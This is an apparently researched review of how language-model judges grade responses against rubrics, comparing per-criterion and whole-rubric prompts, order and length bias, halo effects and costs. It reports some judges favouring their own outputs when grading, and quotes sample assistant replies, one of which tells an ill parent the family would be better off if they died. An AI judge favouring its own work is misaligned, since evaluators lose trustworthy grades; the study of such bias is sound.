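In one exchange, a tired parent asks for a plain answer on whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old and doesn't want a lecture about consulting doctors. The assistant replies that melatonin is generally considered safe for short-term use, gives a typical dose, and says that in the parent's place it would probably try it for a few weeks. When Claude Haiku 5.5 was given only the rule to provide information without giving regulated advice, it found a violation, because the response gave specific doses and a personal recommendation for a child's medication. With all 57 rules, it considered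 the same point and noted that the response should perhaps have mentioned a paediatrician, but concluded that there was no major violation.

It isn't obvious which verdict is right. A cautious doctor might agree with the strict one, while someone who has read the same information on the packet might prefer the lenient one. Liao and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, and they say the Model Spec has none, so their study shows that the two modes differ but not which is more accurate.

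Leniency could even be an improvement. Some of the largest shifts were on style rules, such as being creative, warm or concise. A judge given only the rule "Be creative" may mark down a plain answer to a plain question, whereas a judge given the full set can recognize that the question doesn't call for creativity. Courts interpret statutes similarly, and Liao and colleagues cite the legal principle that a text must be read as a whole. They object that lawmakers usually specify which provision overrides which, while a judge model decides this without showing which rule it put first.

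Two more of their examples support opposite conclusions. In one, an ill parent asks whether the family would be better off if the parent died, and the assistant answers yes, then adds caveats and advice to seek help. With only the rule against encouraging self-harm, the judge found a violation. With the full set of rules, it accepted the response because of the caveats, which is hard to defend. In the other, a user who feels unreal asks for proof of being alive, and the assistant suggests several physical tests, including touching the back of the throat to trigger the gag reflex. With only the rule on preventing imminent harm, a different judge found a violation, which seems like a stretch. With the full set, it found none.

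Without an instruction to go through the whole list, one judge usually discussed only the rules that seemed most likely to apply, and another appeared to pick rules at random. Liao and colleagues therefore tried a prompt that made the judge give a verdict on every rule before the overall one. This made three judges more consistent and two less consistent, so an evaluator can't assume that it will work. Rewriting the rules helped the one judge they tried it on. The successful versions stated which rules take priority and where exceptions apply, and an evaluator with five criteria could easily do the same.

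### How small errors add up

Part of the rise from two rules to 57 would occur even if context had no effect on the judge. Suppose that a judge wrongly finds a violation 2% of the time when it checks a clean response against one rule, and that its errors on different rules are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm over $n$ rules is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^n$$

For two rules this is 4%, and for 57 rules it is 68%. With 57 rules, a second judge that read the whole set at once and was right about every clean response would disagree with the combined separate verdicts on 68% of them. By Liao and colleagues' measure, this would be a high rate of inconsistency, even though all the errors came from the separate calls. Their rule-by-rule comparison avoids the problem because it compares each rule's violation rate across the two modes, so the finding of leniency is more informative than the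 rising curve.

The same arithmetic applies to short rubrics when a response must pass every criterion. The table gives the share of sound responses that the judge would wrongly fail on at least one criterion.

| Number of criteria | 2% false NOs on each | 5% false NOs on each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 5 | 10% | 23% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% |
| 57 | 68% | 95% |

If a judge correctly passes 95% of sound responses on each of five criteria, it will still reject 23% of the responses that deserve five YES verdicts. That is tolerable for SCRIBE's training data, which had to pass every criterion, because the developer can generate more examples to replace the good ones thrown away. The rule is also good at keeping bad examples out. A response with two real faults gets through only if the judge misses both, which happens 1% of the time at a 10% miss rate. But an evaluator who used the same rule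 to report how many of an assistant's answers are sound would greatly underestimate the number.

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), the quality of the checks affected the results far more than their layout did. A checklist written by a language model passed only 20.8% of correct reports when it had four checks, and between 2% and 4% when it had eight or twelve. In a related test with 12 versions of the rubric, multiplying the pass rates of the individual checks predicted the overall pass rate to within 2 points. Six checks written by a person passed 95.8% of correct reports, and 97.9% when the judge read them as a single paragraph. The judge caught every flawed report in both forms.

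Putting all the criteria in one call doesn't stop false NOs from accumulating. A response that needs five YESes still has five chances of a false NO. But the errors can cluster differently. If all the false NOs fall on the same responses, five criteria with a 5% error rate each reject only 5% of sound responses, instead of the 23% they would reject if the errors were independent. A halo effect would push the errors toward the same responses, so whole-rubric grading might reject fewer sound responses, but because of a bias in the judge. An evaluator can deal with accumulation more directly by averaging the verdicts, or by having a person check the responses that fail on just one criterion.

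### Both modes against human labels

Two studies from 2026 do have human labels for individual criteria, and they ran judges both ways. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch used 1,021 texts and 5,003 text-criterion pairs from nine datasets, including chemistry answers, health conversations, learners' essays and chatbot dialogues. Three inexpensive judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, graded everything with one criterion per call and again with the whole rubric in one call, using the same wording for the criteria.

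The two modes were about equally accurate in 16 of the 27 comparisons (three judges on nine sets). Rao and Callison-Burch define "about equally accurate" as a 90% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy that stays within 5 points of zero. Whole-rubric grading was significantly better in two comparisons and significantly worse in two, and the other seven were inconclusive. Both gains were on the learners' essays, where Luna's accuracy rose by 5.9 points and Gemini's by 6.1. The losses were 5.3 points for Luna on answers to online forum questions and 4.5 for Gemini on general assistant replies. Only the two gains remained significant in the main test after correction for the number of comparisons. Without the essays, no judge showed a clear overall difference between the modes.

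The essay result fits Liao and colleagues' findings. All three judges were harsher than the human raters. On a five-level scale, Luna placed the essays an average of 1.28 levels too low with separate calls and 1.05 too low with the whole rubric. Gemini's shortfall shrank from 0.77 to 0.67. Both judges became more lenient, which made them more accurate because they had been too strict. DeepSeek became slightly harsher and was no more accurate. On material where a judge is already too generous, the same shift towards leniency would presumably make it less accurate.

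Although accuracy was similar, switching modes changed 24% of Luna's verdicts, 12% of Gemini's and 23% of DeepSeek's. Some of that is noise, since repeating identical whole-rubric requests on a sample of the texts changed 14%, 7% and 12%. But the mode clearly had an effect beyond the noise, and the changes for the better and for the worse largely cancelled out. A developer who only wants an average pass rate might never notice the difference, but one who reads the individual verdicts to decide what to fix would get a noticeably different list.

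The second study, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger difference on one kind of material. Peng and colleagues collected research reports and coding-agent logs, which record every message, tool call and result. Two groups of people independently labelled whether each output met each criterion. The groups agreed on 90.4% of the labels (kappa 0.81), and Peng and colleagues resolved the rest. They then tested six judges on a fifth of this material, both with one criterion per call and with several.

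On the research reports, putting several criteria in one call made little difference to accuracy. With four per call, the changes ranged from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 1.9. On the coding logs, every judge lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria. Kimi K2.6 lost 31 points with four, and GLM-5.1 lost 35 with five.

A handful of changed verdicts can produce double-digit losses like these. Peng and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria that the judge recognises and the share of unmet ones. They calculate it for each of four categories and average the results. Only 17% of the coding labels are negative, so the test sample of about 170 labels has perhaps 30 negatives, and the smallest category may contain just three. Missing one more of those three would lower the final score by about four points. The results do vary sharply between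 settings, with GPT-OSS-120B gaining 6.6 points at three criteria per call and losing 15.4 at four. The losses are still too consistent across judges to dismiss, but their exact size means little.

The length of the material probably explains much of the contrast. The coding logs average 49,400 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the evidence for a single criterion may be scattered over dozens of steps. The research reports average 7,100 tokens, and the longest text in Rao and Callison-Burch's seven sets with graded scales has 1,114 words. A judge can check a short text against five criteria in one reading, but it is more likely to miss something when it has to search a long log for evidence on all five at once.

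Two further studies favour separate calls, with weaker evidence. In *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), judges checking whether responses followed instructions were more accurate with one criterion at a time, but people had labelled only a limited part of the data. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, measured only whether verdicts stayed the same. On medical conversations with up to ten criteria each, Qwen3-32B gave the same full set of verdicts for just 36% of conversations when it graded the criteria together and separately. That figure is low partly because every verdict had to match. The two modes agreed on 88.7% of individual verdicts, and ten verdicts with that rate of agreement would all match only about 30% of the time. Noise can't account for the difference between modes, since repeated runs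 agreed at least 98% of the time. Changing only the order of the criteria sometimes flipped a verdict.

Yu and colleagues then trained judges to make their whole-rubric verdicts match their separate ones. This made most judges more consistent. But the training assumes that the separate verdicts are better, and no human labels in the study support that assumption.

### What the extra calls cost

In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, grading each criterion separately took 4.9 times as many requests as grading them together, but cost only 1.8 times as much with Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much with DeepSeek. Producing all 5,003 verdicts separately cost $20.59 instead of $11.52 with Gemini, and $1.84 instead of $1.01 with Luna.

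The main reason is that most of the cost comes from the judge's output, and the judge writes a justification for each criterion in either mode. Caching also helped Luna and DeepSeek, but the prompts put the criterion before the text, so Luna's discount covered little more than the general instructions at the start.

Separate calls can be much more expensive than a single call when the material is long. If each call includes a 49,000-token coding log, the judge's output is a small part of the cost, and five calls could cost nearly five times as much as one unless the provider caches the log. But separate calls also seem to help most on coding logs. Peng and colleagues suggest smaller batches as a compromise, though even two criteria per call lowered most of their judges' scores on coding logs.

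### A test that would settle it

Deciding between the modes requires running both on the same responses, with the same wording, and comparing the results with expert labels for each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch come closest to this, but they used only inexpensive judges, ran the whole-rubric prompts eight days after the separate ones, and relied on some doubtful human labels. In the set of general assistant replies, the correctness labels correlate at 0.94 with the overall helpfulness labels, so the annotators may have been grading their general impression rather than correctness. If so, a judge could match the correctness labels by doing the same.

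Experts in such a test should therefore grade one criterion at a time, ideally with different experts for different criteria. The evaluator should count false YESes and false NOs separately, because a shift towards leniency adds false YESes and removes false NOs, which can leave overall accuracy unchanged. The test should also cover both short and long material, and run each mode twice to show how many verdicts change by chance.

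The experts only have to label the verdicts on which the two modes differ, without knowing which mode gave which. Where the modes agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so a label can't help to choose between them. Suppose an evaluator grades 200 responses on five criteria and the modes differ on 150 of the 1,000 verdicts. If the experts side with one mode 87 times and with the other 63 times, the first mode is 2.4 percentage points more accurate over all 1,000 verdicts. That is about the smallest difference an evaluator can distinguish from chance with 150 labels. If the split is closer to even, the evaluator can reasonably choose the cheaper mode.

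## The case against trusting the grades

The choice between one prompt and several matters only if the grades measure what they are supposed to. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted LLM judges before properly checking this. They use measurement theory, a framework from the social sciences, to explain why they think the usual checks miss the main problem, though they don't want to abandon judges.

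### Repeating a verdict and measuring a quality

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result reflects the quality it is meant to measure. Random errors make a judge unreliable, while systematic errors make it invalid. Repeating the grading won't reveal systematic errors because they are the same every time.

If a relevance judge gave a YES to every response of more than 100 words, its verdicts would be the same on every run, but they would measure length rather than relevance. The judge would probably also agree with human graders fairly often, since very short replies tend to leave questions unanswered.

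Sceptics therefore aren't satisfied by a judge's agreement with people, the usual evidence that its grades can be trusted. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that predictors using only the surface form of the answers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, so a judge could match that many votes without understanding any of the answers.

The human grades are also open to doubt. Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of fluency in SummEval. The original annotators rated it from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries. Later studies had judges grade summaries one at a time or in pairs, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and one study didn't define fluency at all. Even if a judge's scores correlate with the human ratings, it isn't clear what either measures.

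For a rubric with several criteria, the most relevant requirement is discriminant validity, which means that grades for different qualities can vary independently. A halo effect makes them rise and fall together. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), grades on five criteria had correlations of 0.45 to 0.74 across 210 attempts, and probably reflected only two or three underlying qualities. Correlation doesn't prove that a judge is confusing the criteria, though, because an agent that gets the facts right is often good at other things too.

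Grades that move in opposite directions are better evidence that a judge distinguishes between criteria. When Fawzi and colleagues gave their fine-tuned model a web search tool, its pass rate rose on tool relevance and fell on correctness, so their judge can't have been basing both grades on one overall impression.

Chen and colleagues propose a more direct test. A valid judge changes its verdict when a small edit alters the quality of an answer, and keeps it when an edit leaves the quality unchanged. For example, making the invented answer with the unsupported claim about week 5 more polite shouldn't affect its correctness verdict. Removing the mention of week 5 should change that verdict from NO to YES and leave relevance at YES. The test needs no human labels, because whoever made the edit knows what should change.

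A judge that passes the first half of the test can still fail the second. Chen and colleagues edited texts to overclaim, either by covering too many situations or by sounding too certain. All seven judges were more sensitive to the same type of overclaiming, even when their grades were equally steady under irrelevant edits.

### The order of responses, options and criteria

A judge that compares two responses may favour one because of its position. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) showed 21 judges the MT-Bench pairs in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points. Qwen 3 8B was off by 19, equivalent to choosing one position 69% of the time. Yet Qwen also had the highest test-retest reliability of the 16 judges they ran repeatedly, at 0.992 out of 1, which shows that a judge can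 be highly consistent and still be biased.

The bias also depends on the task, so an evaluator can't assume that a judge with little order bias on one dataset will have little on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by only 4 points in that study. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries from SummEval, the order of the summaries affected the same model's verdict in 908 comparisons. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one.

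Showing the judge only one response removes this problem completely. But the prompt still lists the possible verdicts in some order, and Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that this order matters too. They gave six open-weight judges a single text and a list of score descriptions, and rotated the list so that each description appeared equally often in each position. With two options, their measure of bias comes down to

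$$V = |2p - 1|$$

where $p$ is the share of choices that fall on the first option. A judge that follows the content picks the first option in one order and the second in the other, which keeps $p$ at one half. Only choices that stick to a position can move it. The average $V$ for Gemma-3-27B was 0.172, so swapping the two descriptions must have changed its verdict on at least 17% of the texts. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figure was 3.5%.

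These percentages may overstate the bias in a well-written YES/NO prompt, because the two descriptions came from a five-point scale and a middling text may have fitted neither. Still, the bias is hard to remove. In a related test with five options, telling the judge to ignore their order reduced it by only 1%, while adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced it by about a third. An evaluator using a prompt like SCRIBE's can check for the bias by running the prompt once with the definition of YES first and once with the definition of NO first, then looking at which verdicts change.

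Xu and colleagues also varied the order of the criteria in whole-rubric prompts. The order had a significant effect in 58 of 60 tests, and in the worst case a criterion's average score moved by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Grading each criterion separately removes this effect.

### Length and the judge's own writing

Longer responses give a judge more material that might seem to meet a criterion, and the judge may mistake detail for quality. Studies from 2023 reported large effects, but Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.011) between the difference in length and the judge's choice for all 21 judges. This is a little hard to reconcile with how well surface predictors did on the same benchmark, unless they relied mostly on features other than length.

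Norman and colleagues used a single prompt for comparing pairs and warn against applying the result more widely. A judge given a one-criterion prompt still sees how long a response is, so the prompt can't remove the preference for longer responses. The prompt may reduce this preference for a criterion such as tool relevance, where the judge has to look at something other than the answer's prose. The preference probably remains for actionability, because a longer answer has more sentences that could count as directions.

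Judges also tend to favour their own responses and those of related models. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied this with prompts that ask for a yes-or-no verdict on one criterion at a time. They began with criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. They then calculated how often each judge passed a criterion that its own output had failed, and divided that by the same rate for unrelated models' outputs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

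On the coding problems, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio is less serious than it looks, because the model was right on 97% of verdicts overall, and a ratio of two small error rates can easily be large. It also doesn't have to mean favouritism, since a model that misreads a problem when writing the code may misread it again when grading and so pass its own mistake. Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how hard it was to grade, to try to rule out an effect of difficulty. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, but this doesn't rule out a repeated misreading.

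On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 favored its own answers by about 4 points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B favored its own by nearly 11. These figures are less certain because the reference grades came from a majority vote of five models. Two Llama judges graded their own answers more harshly than other models' answers.

Grading one response at a time reduces self-preference considerably compared with choosing between two. But Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when the judge graded one criterion per call than when it graded them all together, possibly because a narrow question makes it easier to explain away a failure. Using a judge from another model family is a better remedy, and so is a vote among judges from several families, though the vote didn't remove the bias entirely. SCRIBE used neither, since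 OpenAI models both wrote its training examples and graded the results.

### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words and usually picks among them at random. If YES and NO are about equally likely, the verdict can change from one run to the next. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on that pair.

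This test was hard because it used older judges and answers of nearly equal quality. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the answers between runs, so the order may have caused some of the changes. A clear YES/NO criterion should produce fewer close calls, and repeated runs agreed almost perfectly in Yu and colleagues' test on medical conversations.

The evaluator can reduce the remaining noise by running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict. For Yagubyan's pairs, it took 11 runs for the majority verdict to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time. But voting also makes a judge's errors more consistent. If a judge gives the wrong verdict on a response in 70% of runs, the majority of 11 runs will be wrong 92% of the time.

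Repeated runs of one prompt also can't show whether the verdict depends on the prompt's wording. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes this point and recommends varying the wording to find out. When Yagubyan tried a second prompt with the same meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of cases, although this part of the experiment covered only ten questions.

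Grades still depend on a prompt's wording when the judge grades one criterion at a time, and a rubric with five criteria has five prompts to test. A one-criterion prompt does leave more room for a full definition, which seems to help. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), detailed prompts made scores vary much less with phrasing, but no judge was acceptably consistent on every criterion.

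### What the judge doesn't know

None of these remedies helps a judge that can't determine the correct answer. Norman and colleagues also tested their judges on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. On MT-Bench, where the labels record human preferences, the same 21 judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and second to last on JudgeBench. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement with human preferences could pick one that recognises errors poorly.

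The gap between weak and strong judges suggests that better models will reduce the problem. Norman and colleagues also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so some could presumably have done better. A one-criterion prompt doesn't reduce the problem, because narrowing the question doesn't give the judge a fact it lacks.

A judge needs less knowledge of its own when it has reference material. SCRIBE's correctness judge, for example, can check a claim about how a student did in week 4 against the tool output. The judge's own knowledge can still interfere when it is supposed to grade by the reference answer in its prompt, and *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) is about failures of this kind.

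A second model isn't always an independent check either. Li and colleagues warn in their healthcare review that a judge from the same family as the assistant may have the same gaps in its medical knowledge. It would then pass the errors the assistant is most likely to make.

### Six safety criteria in six languages

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges interpret a criterion the same way. Six judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, all in one prompt: whether it refused the request, was safe, was helpful, explained its decision, gave warnings, and took account of the user's culture. GPT-4o-mini had written the responses to 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and to 56 requests about violence, crime and similar subjects. The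 researchers then translated everything from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi.

The table gives the agreement among the six judges on the English responses. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does, but also works with more than two graders.

| Criterion | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence and crime: raw agreement | Violence and crime: alpha |
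|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Helpfulness | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Safety | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Warnings | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| Explanation | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

On violence and crime, the judges agreed well about refusals and helpfulness, but hardly at all about cultural sensitivity. On advice, they agreed best about explanations. These results only partly support Vishnubhotla and colleagues' conclusion that judges are more dependable on criteria with explicit signs in the text. A warning is a very explicit sign, but agreement about warnings on advice was low, with an alpha of 0.13.

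The safety verdicts on advice show why raw agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. The two figures in the table imply that about 85% of those verdicts were YES. Two judges who answered YES at that rate, regardless of the response, would agree about 75% of the time. The real judges agreed on 73.8%, slightly less than chance.

Much of the disagreement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. The other judges mostly accepted it. They differed over what "safe" means, which the evaluator could settle by adding a sentence to the definition.

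Some comparisons remain uninformative even after correcting for chance. The figures for refusals on advice are what one would expect if only about three of roughly 1,800 verdicts were YES, which would be too few to test whether the judges can recognise a refusal.

The same thing happens when a judge is compared with itself. GPT-4o-mini judged the safety of advice it had written in six languages, and its verdicts agreed 100% across languages only because it passed every response.

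Norman and colleagues report gaps of 34 to 41 points between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, but chance agreement can't account for all of this. With three equally common outcomes, 83% agreement would give a kappa of 0.75, while their judges' kappa was around 0.45. Most of the gap is probably due to the treatment of ties, since the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues didn't try separate prompts, which might have made the six safety criteria more distinct. But splitting the prompt wouldn't have specified which meaning of "safe" Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other judges should use.

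### Rubrics as rules

An evaluator who writes a rubric expects the judge to apply it as a rule, answering YES if the response meets the condition and NO otherwise. Li and colleagues conclude from their review of healthcare studies that judges don't do this reliably. In their view, judges use cues in the text to imitate grading. In the studies they cite, some judges rewarded fluent but inaccurate writing, mistook clear organisation for completeness, or treated a confident tone as a sign of professional credibility.

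A judge based on GPT-4o was supposed to check how items in clinical trial designs had been matched, but it changed the matching problem instead of grading the solution. Another judge graded medical students leniently until its prompt told it to be stricter, even though a rule should give the same result regardless of the tone of the instructions.

A human examiner who is tired or has misunderstood the rubric can make many of the same mistakes, so these failures don't show that LLM judges only imitate grading. The review also includes good results, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.78 between judges and experts across ten studies that reported it.

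Results were generally better when the criterion left less to interpretation. Judges agreed with experts on 89% of verdicts when checking individual statements in hospital summaries against patients' records, compared with 73% when grading mental health counselling. This gives some support to narrow YES/NO prompts, as long as the judge can check the criterion. "Is every claim in the answer supported by the tool output?" is close to a rule the judge can apply, while "Is the answer empathetic?" leaves the judge to decide what counts as empathy, even though it is also a single YES/NO criterion.

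## Keeping correctness apart from style

Factual errors and unclear writing can occur separately in a response, and they need different remedies. An invented fact is still wrong after the prose improves, and better tools won't help the reader follow an unclear explanation.

The judge also needs different evidence for the two criteria. It can grade style from the response alone, but to grade correctness it needs a reference answer, tool output or its own knowledge. Style probably affects correctness verdicts most when the judge has none of these, because it then has little to judge by except how the response sounds.

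Fluent but wrong responses are the most harmful kind, because nothing about them prompts readers to doubt them. Readers will probably check a garbled answer or ask again. To count the fluent but wrong responses, an evaluator needs separate verdicts on correctness and style for every response.

### Combining the two verdicts

Suppose system A is correct 90% of the time and well written 60% of the time, while system B is correct 70% of the time and well written 90% of the time. Averaging the two pass rates gives A 75% and B 80%, so B ranks first even though it is wrong three times as often.

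The evaluator could give correctness more weight. If its weight is $w$, A ranks first when

$$0.9w + 0.6(1-w) > 0.7w + 0.9(1-w)$$

which means that $w$ has to be above 0.6.

Counting only the responses that pass both criteria doesn't put A ahead of B. Only 60% of A's responses are well written, so at most 60% can pass both. B's share is at least 60%, because 30% of its responses are wrong and at most another 10% are correct but badly written.

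The ranking changes if a response must be correct before its style counts. For example, a wrong response could score 0 however well it is written, a correct but badly written one 0.5, and a correct and well-written one 1. In the table, correctness and style are assumed to be independent within each system.

| Rule | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two pass rates | 75 | 80 | B |
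| Share of responses that pass both | 54% | 63% | B |
| Correctness first, half credit for bad writing | 72 | 66.5 | A |
| Correctness only, with style as a tie-breaker | 90 | 70 | A |
| Fluent wrong answers per 100 | 6 | 27 | A |

Giving half credit to a correct but badly written answer is a judgment about how much that answer is worth. System A stays ahead of B as long as such an answer is worth more than about 31% of a well-written one. A badly written answer about a drug dose is worth nearly as much as a well-written one, but an explanation that a young child can't follow may be worth nothing to that child, and B could then be the better system.

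A program should combine the criterion scores, because a judge that gives an overall verdict doesn't show how much weight it gave each criterion. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni and colleagues) cites research by Feuer and colleagues (2025) which found that judges give some criteria much more weight than others. Listing the criteria in the prompt doesn't necessarily help. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested a prompt that asks for scores on accuracy, clarity and three other criteria, followed by a verdict, but the judge can ignore those scores when it chooses the verdict.

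### The halo effect in people and in judges

None of these rules works properly if the correctness verdicts already reflect style. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this problem in human raters in 1920. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an old textbook, gives some of his figures for one rater of 137 aviation cadets. The ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.58 with those for leadership, 0.64 with those for character and 0.51 with those for physique. Intelligence and leadership may well go together, but it is hard to believe that intelligence and physique are that closely related.

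In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in LLM judges. They took 1,000 good texts, such as summaries and paraphrases, and edited them in 18 ways, each meant to damage one quality. GPT-3.5 then graded the original and edited versions on a five-point scale, with one criterion per prompt. The table gives the average drop in score for three of the edits. Non-contradiction, the criterion closest to correctness, means that the text doesn't conflict with its source.

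| Edit | Fluency | Grammar | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 3.65 | 1.22 |
| Passive voice | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| A fact that conflicts with the source | 2.80 | 2.78 | 3.68 |

Spelling mistakes lowered a text's non-contradiction score by more than a point, even though a misspelled word doesn't contradict anything. Awkward wording without errors had little effect. A conflicting fact had a larger effect on the grammar score, lowering it by almost three points although the new sentences were grammatical.

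Rao and Callison-Burch cite this study, along with work by Stureborg and colleagues (2024), as a reason to grade criteria in separate calls. But the judges in the study confused criteria even though each prompt contained only one. Explicitly telling them to rely only on the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at detecting damage relevant to the criterion and worse at ignoring irrelevant damage. Both models are long out of date, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about current judges.

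More specific exclusion instructions might work better. The fluency prompt in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) lists what the judge should ignore, including factual accuracy, persuasiveness and technical density, and states that plain wording can earn full marks. The paper's relevance prompt tells the judge not to penalise ordinary factual errors, but to lower the score if the user explicitly asked for real or verifiable information and the response doesn't try to provide it. This exception is useful because relevance and correctness overlap in that case.

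A correctness prompt needs a similar list. It could tell the judge to ignore tone, formatting and sentence quality, and to grade each claim as stated, without making it stronger or weaker.

### An audit of twelve essay judges

The most thorough recent study of halo in LLM judges is Sunkavalli's audit, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026). Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. Twelve judges from four providers, including several Claude, Llama and Amazon Nova models, graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam. Eleven of them also graded 1,400 English essays; the twelfth was withdrawn by its provider during the study. Each judge graded every essay at least three times. For each Portuguese essay, a single call returned scores for five competencies, each worth up to 200 points.

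The judges differed most in severity. Llama 3.3 70B scored the Portuguese essays 30 points above the human reference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it. Yet all twelve judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because scoring every essay lower by the same amount doesn't change a correlation. Severity also changed in all five comparisons between model versions, by up to 133 points. Adjusting each judge's scores with 100 human-graded essays reduced the typical error only from 191 points to 160, which suggests that much of the disagreement was about particular essays.

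Two of the pre-registered predictions failed. Correcting for severity didn't reliably change which judges agreed best with people, and version changes did affect agreement with people. Repeated grading made the scores more stable, but on three of the four English essay sets, even the best judge's error was larger than the error between the two trained human raters.

To measure halo, Sunkavalli couldn't simply correlate a judge's five scores, since good writers tend to do well on all five competencies. The audit instead uses a many-facet Rasch model, which predicts each score from the essay's overall quality and the judge's severity, among other things:

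$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \rho_r - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log odds that the judge gives score level $k$ rather than the level below. On the right, $\theta_n$ is the quality of essay $n$, $\alpha_j$ the severity of judge $j$, $\delta_d$ the difficulty of competency $d$, $\rho_r$ an adjustment for the grading round, and $\tau_k$ the difficulty of reaching level $k$.

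The residual is the difference between the judge's actual score and the score that the model predicts. Suppose the model predicts 120 points for both grammar and argument, but the judge gives 160 for each. Both residuals are positive. If a judge's residuals for different competencies keep rising and falling together like this, something about the essay as a whole is influencing the separate scores. Sunkavalli standardises the residuals and averages their correlations over the ten possible pairs of competencies:

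$$\text{halo}_j = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{c<d} \text{corr}(z_{jc}, z_{jd})$$

Halo averaged 0.264 across the twelve judges, with individual values from 0.15 for two Claude Sonnet versions to 0.49 for Nova 2 Lite. The human raters used for comparison had graded two of the English essay sets. Their halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, and 0.148 when pooled. Sunkavalli had predicted that the judges would exceed the human value by more than 0.10, and they narrowly did, with a difference of 0.116.

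This comparison used different essays, languages and scoring categories for the judges and the humans. Sunkavalli therefore had the judges grade the same English essays in the same categories as the human raters and fitted one model to both groups, which reversed the result.

| Comparison | LLM judges | Trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Different essays (pre-registered) | 0.15 to 0.49, mean 0.26 | 0.00 to 0.07 on set 7, 0.26 on set 8 |
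| Same essays, set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays, set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On each set, no judge had more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. The human raters' grades were the same in both comparisons, but their measured halo rose sharply because the new model also included the judges. Sunkavalli warns that halo figures depend so heavily on this calibration, and on the essays and scoring categories, that comparing them across studies is meaningless. Sunkavalli considers the same-essay result the better estimate but leaves the question open, partly because that check was added only after the original result was known.

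In a smaller experiment in the audit, six of the cheaper judges graded 125 Portuguese essays again, with a separate call for each competency. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. The calibration problem affects this comparison less because the judges and essays are the same. Separate calls therefore seem to remove about half of the halo that the audit's method detects.

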